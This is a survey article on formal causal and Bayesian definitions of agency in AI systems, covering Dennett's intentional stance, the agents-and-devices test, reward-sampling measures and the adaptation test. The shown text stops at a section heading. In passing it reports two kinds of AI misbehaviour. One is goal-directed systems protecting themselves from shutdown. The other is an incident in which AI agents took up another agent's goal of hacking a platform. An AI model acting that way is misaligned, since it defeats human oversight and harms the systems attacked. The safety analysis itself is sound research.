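# Formal causal and Bayesian definitions of agency in AI systems

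## What a formal definition of agency has to decide

An agent, in philosophy and in artificial intelligence, is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. People are agents and stones are not, but thermostats, insects, chess programs, and AI systems that browse the web and run code for users fall somewhere in between. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) summarize the standard philosophical theory, which defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, meaning action that mental states such as goals can explain. This theory is hard to apply to machines because there is no agreed way to look inside one and find a goal. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have therefore looked for mathematical definitions that someone could check against a system's behavior.

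### The physical and the intentional stance

Most of this work derives from an idea in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways to predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. Under the physical stance, a person works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which for a computer is feasible only in principle because it would take far too much work. Under the design stance, the person assumes that the machine runs its program correctly and follows the program through. Under the intentional stance, the person assumes that the machine has certain information and goals, works out the most rational move given the rules of chess, and predicts that move. This is quicker than the design stance but less reliable, because the prediction can fail if the program plays badly as well as if the machine breaks down.

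*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) leaves the design stance aside and uses three of Dennett's examples to compare the physical and intentional stances. For a falling stone, the physical description is simpler, because Newton's laws directly give its parabolic path. Someone who said the stone "wants to reach the ground" would still have to explain why it takes that curve and no other. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. For a program that plays Go well, the intentional description is simpler, because "it wants to win at Go" fits in one line, while the mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

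So far this looks like a rule for choosing the more convenient description, and such a rule is easy to abuse. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, imagined a lectern that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. Dennett answered that the stance adds no predictive power here, because the observer already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Any formal definition needs some equivalent of that answer, or it will count everything as an agent with a goal chosen to match its behaviour.

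A harder dispute is whether agency depends on the observer. Dennett held that a stockbroker is a believer even if a being that could calculate the path of every particle could predict the broker without referring to beliefs and desires. In his view, observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact, and the calculating being would miss a real pattern. Orseau and colleagues give the observer a larger role. Their classification depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently it can apply each stance, and they explicitly treat the probability they compute as subjective.

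### Why AI safety wants a definition, and has not settled on one

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that a definition of agency matters for safety. A system that competently pursues a goal can do harm in situations its designers did not anticipate. It may also acquire resources or protect itself from shutdown, because those steps help with almost any goal. To analyse such risks, engineers need to know which parts of a system are agents, and a mistake about this can make the safety analysis wrong. MacDermott and colleagues add that agency has become a focus of capability evaluations and governance, and that some prominent researchers want AI developers to build systems that are explicitly not agents. That proposal especially needs a test for agency, because without one nobody can tell whether a developer has succeeded.

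A long-standing objection to attributing agency to software is that software has no goals and that any goal belongs to the human operator. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, Levine (2026) accepts this for calculators and compilers but thinks it is becoming less convincing for AI agents. He cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site. By his account, the goal came from another AI agent, not a human.

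Levine's September 2026 survey devotes a section to the question "What is an agent?" but does not settle it. "Pending a definition", he writes, one can still take measurements, such as the length of task that AI systems can complete about half the time. That figure tracks something related to agency but does not define a goal or a belief. He then describes two traditions that could lead to a definition. In economics and game theory, an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. In one school of theoretical neuroscience, an agent is a predictor whose goal is a probability distribution over what it would like to observe. For example, a creature that "expects" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Each account can largely be translated into the other, although the predictor values gaining information directly,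 while the utility maximiser values it only as a means. Both accounts assume a system that already has a model of the world, beliefs and a policy, so they describe how an agent works but offer limited help in deciding whether a particular machine is one.

Kenton and colleagues list further candidate definitions of an agent, including a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of configurations, and a system with self-awareness, planning and four other properties. These definitions describe different properties, and there is no agreement on which one is agency.

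### Whether, which and how strongly

Some of the disagreement comes from conflating whether a system is an agent, which goal it has, and how strongly its behaviour is organised around that goal.

The question of which goal a system has is the one with the longest technical history. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer, from a record of someone's actions, the reward those actions seem to be aimed at. Orseau and colleagues point out that these methods do not establish whether the thing under study was an agent. Given the track of a falling stone, such a method would still search for the reward that fits best. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish their project from this work on similar grounds, because they want to know to what extent a system can be seen as optimising a goal.

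A system's goal can also be unclear when its behaviour is easy to observe. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. A mouse that walks away from cheese may dislike it, or may like it and be wrong about where it is. An observer can have good reason to suspect that a system has a goal without being able to say what the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues mention a content recommender that seems to be influencing its users' preferences in some direction nobody has identified.

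### A mouse, some cheese and the basic concepts

A simple example, adapted from one that MacDermott and colleagues use, makes the formal vocabulary easier to follow. A mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. A piece of cheese lies in the left or right square with equal probability, and S is its position. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right, and D is its move. T is whether the mouse gets the cheese.

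A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each thing the system may have observed. For example, the mouse's policy might be to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. In Orseau and colleagues' general definition, these probabilities may depend on the whole history of observations and actions. The *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation for each history. For the mouse, a coin toss places the cheese, and stepping into the square with the cheese gets it.

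A *utility function* gives a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the system is assumed to prefer. If cheese gets +1 and no cheese gets −1, the policy above has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The utilities are the observer's hypothesis about the mouse, and the definition doesn't require them to exist anywhere in its head.

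Most problems take more than one step. In a *Markov decision process*, the situation at each step is a state, here the positions of the mouse and the cheese in a longer corridor. The mouse sees the state and acts, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the action. The total utility is the sum of the utilities at each step. If the mouse can only smell the direction of the cheese and does not know its own position in the corridor, the process is *partially observable*.

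Cause and effect need a graph. A *causal Bayesian network* has a node for each variable and arrows for direct causal influence. For the three-square mouse the arrows run from S to D, because the mouse reacts to the cheese, and from both S and D to T. The probability of any combination of values is then a product with one factor per variable:

P(s, d, t) = P(s) · P(d | s) · P(t | s, d)

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. Forcing the mouse left, for example, is written do(D = left). We compute the effects by deleting the factor for D, substituting the forced value, and keeping the other factors as they were. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, an observer who sees it walk left can infer that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8, but an experimenter who pushes it left can infer nothing about the cheese, and the mouse gets it half the time. An intervention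 can also change how a variable depends on its causes without fixing its value, for instance by making the floor slippery.

A *causal influence diagram* divides the variables of such a graph into decisions, chance variables and utilities. In the mouse's diagram, D is the decision, S and T are chance variables, and a new node, U, is the utility of getting the cheese. The diagram leaves the probabilities for D unspecified until a policy supplies them, which makes the diagram an ordinary network again. A diagram that may contain several agents is called a *game graph*.

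Most of the philosophical difficulty lies in moving from the network to the diagram. The network records what the mouse does. The diagram also labels one of the variables as a decision and another as what that decision is for. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume the causal model of an agent without much justification, and a definition of agency ought to specify what would justify it.

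### Four things that "never updates" can mean

Many AI systems stop changing after training, and the proposed definitions differ on whether these systems are agents. But systems that never update can be quite different from one another.

It can mean *constant output*. Dennett's lectern does the same thing whatever happens around it, and so does a mouse that always goes left regardless of the cheese.

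It can mean *a fixed reaction to the current input*. A thermostat switches on and off by an unchanging rule and has no memory. Levine shows how brittle this is with an intervention that connects the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. Dennett made a similar point in 1981, saying that the same control mechanism, attached to other sensors and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He argued that systems with richer connections to the world are harder to transplant because they register the change and respond to it.

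It can mean *fixed weights with a changing memory or context*. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A language model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, but its input includes the growing text of that conversation. This can amount to learning. For example, a mouse that follows the fixed rule "go to the side where cheese has turned up more often" still finds out which side is better and acts on it. Levine's formal agent also has a fixed model of the world and changing beliefs, but if it is unsure how the world works, its beliefs can include beliefs about that. Whether such a system "changes its policy" depends on the definition of policy. A rule from whole histories to actions stays constant, while a rule from the present observation to an action changes as the memory fills up.

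Finally, it can mean *no further training*. This describes how the system was produced and is compatible with any of the behaviour above. A language model may still adapt to its input after its training has ended for good, and a thermostat was never trained at all.

A *frozen policy* here means a policy that no longer changes, although its actions may still vary with its inputs. The lectern has a frozen policy, but so do some systems that are much harder to dismiss as agents.

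### The puzzle of the Go network

AlphaGo, the Go program DeepMind presented in 2016, contained a policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each move. The full program also searched through possible continuations. Orseau and colleagues observe that the network plays at a high level even without this search, and they call it "entirely reactive". Nothing in it changes from one game to the next. By Dennett's standard, it is still a strong candidate for the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights.

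Suppose someone reverses the rules so that the player with less territory wins. The trained network would keep choosing the same moves and lose. A new training run under the new rules would produce a different network. That is a reason to locate the goal in the training, although the training is over and the moves still come from the network.

Three formal proposals are relevant to this case. Orseau and colleagues (2018) used Bayes' rule to compare two descriptions of a system's recorded behaviour, one as an agent with a goal and one as a device that maps inputs to outputs. Kenton and colleagues (2022) defined an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance one can predict a policy by assuming it pursues a given goal.

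## Comparing an agent description with a device description

The agents-and-devices test of Orseau and colleagues needs only a step-by-step record of a system's inputs and outputs. The test calculates how probable the recorded outputs would be if the system were a device and if it were an agent. This probability is called the likelihood of each hypothesis, and the hypothesis with the higher likelihood becomes more credible.

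Neither hypothesis predicts anything by itself, because there are countless possible devices and an agent could have any goal. The test therefore turns each hypothesis into a *mixture*, a weighted average of the predictions from all the devices, or all the goals, that the observer considers.

### The two mixtures

In this formalism, a device is a function from the history of inputs and outputs to probabilities for the next output. A policy has the same form, so anything an agent does also has a device description. An observer giving a device description writes this function down directly, while one giving an agent description writes down a goal and calculates the function from it.

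The device mixture is

M_d(outputs | inputs) = Σ_d w_d · d(outputs | inputs)

where the weight w_d says how plausible device d was before any evidence came in, and the weights add up to 1.

Describing a system as an agent takes more work than describing it as a device. The observer picks a utility function u and a model of the environment, then computes the value of each available action, which is its immediate utility plus the discounted value of everything that follows if the agent keeps choosing the best actions. If the model is uncertain, the modelled agent updates it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. At every step, one or more actions have the highest value.

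A perfect agent would always take a best action, and a single slip would then reduce the likelihood of the whole hypothesis to zero. Orseau and colleagues therefore use *epsilon-greedy* policies. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes a best action, choosing evenly if several tie, and with probability ε it takes one of the others, again choosing evenly. The observer doesn't know ε, so the test averages over every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight. The average has a closed form. If the record has T steps and the system took a best action on T⁺ of them, then

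P(outputs | u) = (∏ₜ 1/kₜ) · 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)]

Here kₜ is the number of best actions at step t if the system took one of them, and the number of other actions if it did not. C(T, T⁺) counts the ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. The second factor comes from integrating (1 − ε) to the power T⁺ times ε to the power T − T⁺. The agent mixture M_g is the weighted average of these likelihoods over all goals.

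This much is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer puts prior weights on possible rewards, computes how probable the recorded actions would be under each, and reweights accordingly. Normally the result is a ranking of rewards. The test adds the likelihoods up instead, so that the agent hypothesis as a whole can compete with the device hypothesis. With a prior of one half for each,

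P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The same calculation also gives a posterior for every single goal and every single device.

For their experiments, Orseau and colleagues needed a concrete set of devices. Theirs react to a *context*, which consists of the kind of cell in front of the system and the last action it took. Each context has its own unknown probabilities for the available actions, and the prior treats all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely. With A actions, T_c visits to context c, and action i taken T_c,i times there, the device likelihood is

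M_d = ∏_c (A − 1)! · ∏ᵢ (T_c,i)! / (T_c + A − 1)!

### A worked example with ten steps

Suppose a system can move up, down, left or right, and it moves right ten times in a row while its context stays the same. The observer considers four equally weighted goals. Moving right is the single best action for one of them and a mistake for the other three.

The device likelihood is 3! · 10! / 13! = 1/286, the product of the probabilities that the device mixture assigns to the ten moves to the right. At the start, it assigns each action a probability of 1/4. After one move to the right, the probability of another is 2/5, then 3/6, and so on up to 10/13 at the tenth step.

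For the goal that fits, all ten steps are best actions, so the likelihood is 1/11. This also builds up in steps, from 1/2 for the first move through 2/3 to 10/11 for the last. The fitting goal has a weight of 1/4, which gives 1/44. The other three goals add about one part in a million. The posterior is

P(agent | record) = (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87

After one step it would have been exactly one half, and after a hundred steps it would be 0.998.

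This result is slightly worrying because "keep moving right" is about as simple as a device can get, yet a longer record favours the agent description more strongly. The difference comes from the priors, because the device mixture has a separate unknown probability for each of four actions, while a goal has only one unknown, ε. Orseau and colleagues describe their devices in words as fixed rules with occasional errors. Taken literally, that means four rules of the form "always go this way", each with a weight of 1/4, and a single unknown error rate. The device likelihood is then also 1/44, and the posterior stays at one half however long the system keeps going. The 0.87 therefore comes entirely from the choice of prior over devices.

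### The grid-world paths

In the experiments, a yellow triangle moves through a small grid with walls and four balloons, which are red, green, blue and magenta. Each of the four candidate goals is to reach a different balloon, with a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 everywhere else. The triangle can face six kinds of cell and has four possible last actions, which makes 24 contexts and about 3 × 10¹⁴ different fixed rules.

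The experimenter chose the triangle's paths. No system with a goal or a wall-following mechanism produced them, so there was no correct label to recover. The results show whether the calculated label for each path matches the one a person would give it. Orseau and colleagues suggest a comparison with human judgements as further work.

The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the likelihoods, so lower is better. A gap of 1 between the two columns multiplies the odds in favor of the lower-scoring description by about 2.7.

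| Path | Device | Agent | Better description, and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, 19.47 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, 6.85 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, 11.49 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device, 25.46 |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, 34.18 |
| The same path, if agents cannot switch goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | device, 27.66 |
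| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, 2.47 |

Circling suits the device description because the last action is enough to predict the next one. In the smallest possible circle, with a turn at every step, each of four contexts occurs about six times, and the device formula gives roughly 17.7, close to the reported score. The triangle approaches each balloon about as often as it moves away, and the agent mixture does worse than a uniform guess among four actions, which would score 25 × ln 4 = 34.66.

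For the wall-following device, the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the triangle's path far better than any of the four balloon goals does. (The paper's printed posterior for this run corresponds to a gap of about 17, not the 25 that its likelihoods imply, but the device description wins easily either way.) An onlooker might say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that goal was not on the list, so the result doesn't show how well it would have predicted the path.

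The test favours the agent description more strongly for the roundabout route, which took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, than for the perfectly direct one. The odds are nearly 100,000 to 1 for the roundabout route and about 940 to 1 for the direct route, because a longer record holds more evidence. The posterior therefore measures confidence that the agent description is the better one, not how strongly a system pursues its goal.

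For random moves, the device posterior of 0.92 is only weak evidence that the device description fits. Guessing uniformly among the four moves would give a log loss of 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, which is better than both mixtures. The device mixture has the higher posterior only because it loses slightly less from fitting noise. Since the two posteriors must add up to 1, they can't show that both descriptions are bad, so an observer has to check the likelihoods.

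On the switching path, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards the green one before it arrives. The psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had pointed out that people often change goals midway, so Orseau and colleagues replaced the fixed goal with a *switching prior*, which gives a probability of 1/(t + 1) to a change of goal at step t. This prior did not combine well with the exact average over ε, so they used 50 evenly spaced values of ε instead. If the system never switches goals, the prior worsens the agent score by at most ln(t + 1), or about 4 units after 66 steps. If the system does switch, the improvement can be much larger. On this path it was almost 62 units, which changed the classification from a confident "device" to a confident "agent".

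The posteriors for the separate goals also change sensibly as the triangle moves. When it sets off for the green balloon, they stay spread over several destinations while its route fits more than one, and concentrate on green only after the triangle enters the middle corridor.

The devices may have been at a disadvantage in these experiments, because the agent models use the triangle's row and column and a full map of the grid, while a device's input is only the cell in front and the last action. But giving devices the position as their context would not help much on a direct route. Such a route enters every cell for the first time, and the device formula gives a probability of 1/4 to whatever happens in a new context. The best argument for the test is that a goal, unlike a table of reactions, predicts the right move in a cell the system has never visited. This argument would be more convincing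 if some of the devices had a memory of their own, as a counterpart to the agents that can switch goals.

### How priors drive the answer

Because the comparison depends so much on the weights, it would help to have a prior that isn't tailored to the problem. The standard candidate is Solomonoff's prior, which gives every computer program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ) and so favors short programs, in line with Occam's razor. One can then express numerically Dennett's idea that some systems have a much shorter description as agents, by giving a goal u the weight 2^(−ℓ(u)) and comparing it with devices weighted in the same way. Nobody can compute this prior exactly, and a program's length depends on the programming language of the chosen reference computer.

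Orseau and colleagues write that under Solomonoff's prior the bias from the starting weights quickly vanishes as the record grows. That is true of prediction, since the device mixture soon predicts nearly as well as the best program in it. It is not true of the classification. They mention the reason themselves: the set of all programs includes an *interpreter* for agents, a program that takes a goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. Let c be the length of this interpreter in bits, including whatever model of the environment it needs. Every goal of length ℓ(u) then has a device description of length about ℓ(u) + c, so that

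M_d ≥ 2^(−c) · M_g

and the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2^c, however much evidence there is. If c is 1,000 bits, this limit has no practical importance. But c depends on the reference computer. On a computer with planning built in, one bit might be enough to call the planner, and the probability of "agent" could never rise above 2/3.

A second option, the *speed prior*, also penalises programs for the time they take to run. Planning is slow, so a device that contains a planner gets a heavy penalty, and the limit set by the interpreter becomes much weaker. This prior has the advantage of being computable, but it creates the opposite problem. The agent description isn't penalised for planning time, because the observer solves the planning equations outside the program being timed. If every device can also be written as a goal, nearly everything will look like an agent.

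To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising the agents, for example by giving each goal the weight 2^(−2ℓ(u)). The weight of a 20-bit goal then drops from about one in a million to about one in a trillion. Roughly speaking, a goal now has to be less than half as long as the time-penalised device description to win. They offer the factor of two as an example and don't derive it, and a factor of 1.5 or 3 would move the boundary between agents and devices.

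Their experiments gave each of the four balloons a weight of 1/4 instead of using either of these priors. MacDermott and colleagues, who call the test the work closest to their own, describe it by its Solomonoff prior, which was proposed in theory but not used in the grid world experiments.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

The claim that every device can be described as pursuing a goal has a good deal of support. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues (2025) cite the classical result from inverse reinforcement learning that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since no action is then worse than another. They conclude that for nearly all systems with inputs and outputs, whether the system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on an arbitrary reference point.

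The zero reward itself does not undermine the Bayesian test. If all four actions are always best, the agent likelihood of ten steps is 1/4¹⁰ · 1/11, or about one in 11.5 million. The likelihood is low because a goal that permits every action doesn't help predict which one the agent will take.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs and looks for beliefs and a goal that would make those responses optimal. The theorist can invent both the environment the system "believes" it is in and the event that counts as success. They prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some such combination. In their construction, the system believes that it must do exactly what it in fact does, and that any deviation will permanently ruin its chances of success. They call the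 result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and name the 2018 test as an approach that has to overcome it. McGregor was one of the test's three authors, so this is partly a criticism of his own earlier work.

A goal constructed to fit a device's behaviour contains a full description of that behaviour, so it is at least about as long as the device description. An observer whose prior favours shorter descriptions therefore has no reason to prefer it. Dennett made roughly the same point about the lectern. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework only identifies which attributions are consistent and cannot rank them, and they doubt that this kind of attribution would ever be useful. The theorem refutes the idea that agents are the systems whose behaviour is optimal for something. It does not rule out comparing descriptions, but the result of that comparison then depends entirely on the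 prior.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a partially observable decision problem and a model of a system's internal dynamics. They check whether the internal states can consistently be interpreted as beliefs about the hidden part of the problem, and whether the system's actions are optimal given those beliefs. This method doesn't compare agent and device descriptions, so it needs no prior over devices, but it requires the observer to know the internal dynamics, which the 2018 test was designed not to need.

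The grid world allows only four goals, which prevents an observer from inventing a goal to fit the behaviour. But Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that there is no neutral way to choose such a list. Their main target is the later measure MEG, but the argument applies to any method that starts from a list of goals. For example, a mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat the cheese now or just secure it for later. Behavioural measures assume that an observer can count goals and distinguish a goal from the same goal with an added condition.

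In the worked example, changing the list of goals changes the posterior even though the system's behaviour stays the same. If the observer adds goals that do not predict the ten steps to the right, bringing the total to 26, the agent likelihood falls to 1/286 and the posterior is exactly one half. With 100 goals, the posterior is 0.21. If the observer instead keeps the original four goals but splits the one that predicts the path into "reach the balloon" and "reach the balloon and stay there", two goals out of five predict the path and the posterior rises to 0.91.

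Orseau and colleagues probably would not object to this dependence on the list of goals, because they treat the probability as subjective. A subjective probability makes sense for modelling how observers classify things. It is less suitable for a regulator who wants to know whether a company has built an agent, because the company and the regulator could each choose a defensible list of goals and get different answers.

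### A later version that samples rewards

The sum over all goals is also a practical obstacle, because outside a small grid it is infeasible to list every possible goal and solve the planning problem for each. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, keep the Bayesian ratio but replace the sum with samples from two procedures. The first draws a reward function at random and takes a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. The second draws a policy uniformly from all possible policies. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the first procedure divided by its probability under the second. If a coin toss decides which procedure to use, Bayes' rule turns this ratio into p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy came from the first. A classifier trained on examples can estimate p without computing the sum. A variant samples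 *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, as a stand-in for simple goals.

They first tried this on 10,000 small random decision processes with ten states and four actions. The best clue that a policy came from a reward was that it seldom stayed in the same state forever, followed by its passing through states with many exits. This agrees with earlier theoretical work on why optimal policies tend to keep many options available.

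In Taxi, a standard simulated task in which a cab picks up and delivers a passenger, the classifiers could distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from policies trained on ordinary ones. But when Xu and Rivera scrambled 70 to 80 actions of a trained policy so that the cab got stuck in loops, the ratings stayed roughly the same, although a measure of goal-directedness should change in that case. Xu and Rivera describe these experiments as inconclusive.

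They also fine-tuned two versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, one with a training signal from every token and the other with a signal from a single random token. A classifier given the models' internal activations learned to distinguish the two versions, and it still worked on models trained on a different set of problems. The classifier detects how the training signal was computed. This is relevant to goals only if training on one token resembles having a sparse reward, which they assume.

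The change of rival hypothesis matters more than the sampling. Orseau and colleagues compare agents with devices that have some structure, which is why their method classifies the wall-follower as a device. Under uniform sampling, every policy is equally probable, so a simple reactive rule is no more probable than a set of arbitrary responses. The ratio can therefore separate optimal behaviour from noise, but it does little to identify simple mechanisms. Xu and Rivera concede that uniform sampling only roughly approximates the original device mixture, which they find more elegant.

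### A single choice between two actions

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the test before presenting their own definition. They read the test as a claim that an agent's behaviour can be compressed into a short description in terms of an objective. They say this cannot work in very simple settings. If a system makes one decision between two options, its policy already has a very short description, so an objective cannot compress it further.

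For one choice between two actions, the device likelihood is 1/2. Any goal with a single best action also gives 1/2, whether or not the system took that action, because ε could take any value. The posterior therefore doesn't change. As long as the situation stays the same, the two formulas are algebraically identical for two actions, so the posterior would still be 1/2 after a million choices.

The comparison can favour the agent description when the situation varies. Suppose the mouse in the three squares goes to the cheese in all ten trials, with the cheese five times on each side. A device's response must be learned separately for each side, so the device description gives this behaviour a probability of 1/6 · 1/6 = 1/36. The goal "get the cheese" covers both sides and gives it a probability of 1/11. If that is the only goal considered, the posterior for "agent" is 36/47, or about 0.77,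 and it rises to 0.96 after a hundred such trials divided evenly between the sides.

Even this depends on the generous prior over action probabilities. There are only four fixed rules for the mouse: towards the cheese, away from it, always left and always right. If the devices are these four rules with a shared error rate, the posterior levels off at about 2/3, no matter how many trials there are. The objection therefore survives in a milder form. A small system can supply some evidence of agency, but with a natural choice of devices the total amount is limited, and it never becomes decisive. (There is an oddity here too. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the same 0.77, with "get the cheese" still the only goal on the list. The prior allows ε to be as high as 1, and with only two actions, always choosing wrongly is perfectly predictable.)

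For safety work this limitation may not matter much, since the AI systems people worry about make long sequences of varied decisions. It matters more for causal models like those Kenton and colleagues use, in which a whole decision problem may consist of one variable with two values.

### The rock that fits the pipe

The second objection concerns a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, which makes it optimal for reducing the flow of water. Kenton and colleagues argue that a test based only on what a system actually does may wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

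Whether the rock counts as an agent depends on what the observer thinks it could have done instead. If staying put is its only possible output, both descriptions predict its behaviour with certainty and the posterior stays at one half. Suppose instead that the observer models the rock as having four options, of which only staying put blocks the pipe, and includes "reduce the flow" in a list of four possible goals. If staying put is a mistake for the other three goals, the calculation is the same as in the worked example, and the probability that the rock is an agent is 0.87 after ten steps and 0.998 after a hundred. The objection therefore succeeds against the formulas that Orseau and colleagues used in their grid world.

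The observer might reply that a rock cannot move, so its supposed options would all have the same effect. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a similar case, a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, for which random and optimal behaviour are indistinguishable. Under this assumption, the Bayesian test correctly classifies the rock as a device, because all four options tie for best and the agent likelihood of ten steps drops to one in 11.5 million. The rock's record is the same as before, and only the observer's model of the environment has changed.

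A prior based on description length gives a more principled reply. "Stay put" is a very short program, and it is hard to see how a goal that picks out the flow of water through this pipe could be shorter. A measure by Vanessa Kosoy (2023), which Xu and Rivera set out in their appendix, formalizes the same idea. Roughly, it takes the length of the shortest policy that achieves a goal at least as well as the system does, and subtracts the length of the description of the goal and its environment. The system's score is the largest such difference over all goals and environments. The shortest policy that does as well as the rock in the pipe is trivial, so that goal adds nothing to the rock's score. A high score requires a goal that is easy to state but hard to achieve. Like Solomonoff's prior, the measure relies on shortest programs, which can't be computed in general.

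So a sensible prior solves the problem of the rock, but a more complicated accident is harder to handle. A table might list reactions to a thousand different situations, each with four possible responses, and every entry might happen to be optimal for some simple goal. Written out in full, the table takes 2,000 bits. The goal takes far fewer, so the test will classify the table as an agent, with overwhelming confidence. A Bayesian can defend this result by arguing that the chance of such an accident is one in 4¹⁰⁰⁰, so something must have selected the entries for their effect, whether a designer, a training run or evolution.

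That defence is sound, but it means the test has only detected something about the table's history. It doesn't show that the table would respond if its actions began to have different effects, which is what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. They object to calling the rock an agent because it would stay where it was if the pipe were wider. AlphaGo's policy network, which the test would presumably classify as an agent, wouldn't respond to a change in its actions' effects either.

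However, Bayes' rule can also be applied to a record that covers more than one environment. Suppose the observer records the rock for ten steps in the narrow pipe and then for ten more in a wide one, where staying put no longer reduces the flow but one of the other options would. Under the version of the test that had classified the rock as an agent, the odds are now about fifty million to one in favour of a device. The calculation assumes that an agent in the rock's place would have known about the wider pipe. A beaver that had not yet noticed the change would also have stayed where it was, and the test would have treated that as evidence for a device.

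## Testing whether a system adapts to changed consequences

A system can respond to a change in the effects of its actions only if it has a chance to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues (preprint 2022, journal version 2023) include that chance in their definition of an agent.

"Discovering Agents" starts from Dennett's idea that agents are systems "moved by reasons", which it takes to mean that an agent picks an action because it expects the action to lead to an outcome it wants. For example, a firm may set its price to maximise profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm knew this, it would probably charge something else. The paper's definition, the adaptation test, requires any agent to adapt in this way when it knows its actions would have different consequences.

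To run this test, the experimenter changes what the system's actions lead to, lets the system learn of the change, and checks whether its policy changes. The experimenter doesn't have to look for beliefs, even though words like "expects" and "knew" make this sound like a test for them.

### Variables for how the world works

In an ordinary causal network, the variables stand for events, such as the mouse's move or its arrival at the cheese. The slipperiness of the floor and the mouse's policy are represented only by the probabilities of these events. To test whether the policy responds to the slipperiness, an experimenter needs a variable for each.

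Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, introduced *mechanism variables* for games, where a player's best strategy usually depends on the payoffs and on what the other players do. They give each original variable in the graph, which they call an *object-level variable*, a mechanism variable as an extra cause. The value of the mechanism variable is the whole rule by which the object-level variable depends on its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule, and the mechanism of any other variable is its table of conditional probabilities.

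Kenton and colleagues turn this into a *mechanised structural causal model*. "Structural" means that each variable is a function of its causes and random noise. Unlike Hammond and colleagues in their games, they don't label any variable as a decision or a utility, because the test is meant to identify which variables are which. Each object-level variable V has exactly one mechanism variable, written Ṽ. Arrows can run between object-level variables, from a mechanism to its own variable, or from one mechanism to another. Object-level arrows may not form a loop, but mechanism arrows may, since two players can each choose a strategy in response to the other's.

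Arrows between mechanisms are unusual in causal modelling because researchers generally assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one does not change the others. In the classic example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but temperature depends on altitude in the same way in all of them. A firm's pricing rule, by contrast, changes when customers start to respond differently to prices. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the independence assumption fails for agents' decision rules. The adaptation test is in effect a search for places in a system where the assumption fails.

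The model also separates two kinds of experiment. An object-level intervention sets a variable to a value without changing any mechanism. Hammond and colleagues call this *post-policy* because it comes after the agents have chosen their policies, so the agents can't take it into account when choosing them. A mechanism intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes. This is *pre-policy* because the agents know about the change when they choose their policies.

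In the running example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring system decides whether to offer the worker a job. Suppose someone forces one worker to go to university after both sides have settled their policies. The hiring system still treats a degree as it did before. To predict the result of this post-policy intervention, one solves the original game and then makes the change. Now suppose everyone knows from the start that a lottery hands out the university places. A degree no longer shows that a worker is hard-working, so the firm may want a different hiring rule. This is a pre-policy intervention, and to predict its result, one makes the change first and then solves the new game.

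*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to cases where each agent knows about some interventions but not others, as when the firm has heard about the lottery but the worker hasn't.

### The mouse on ice

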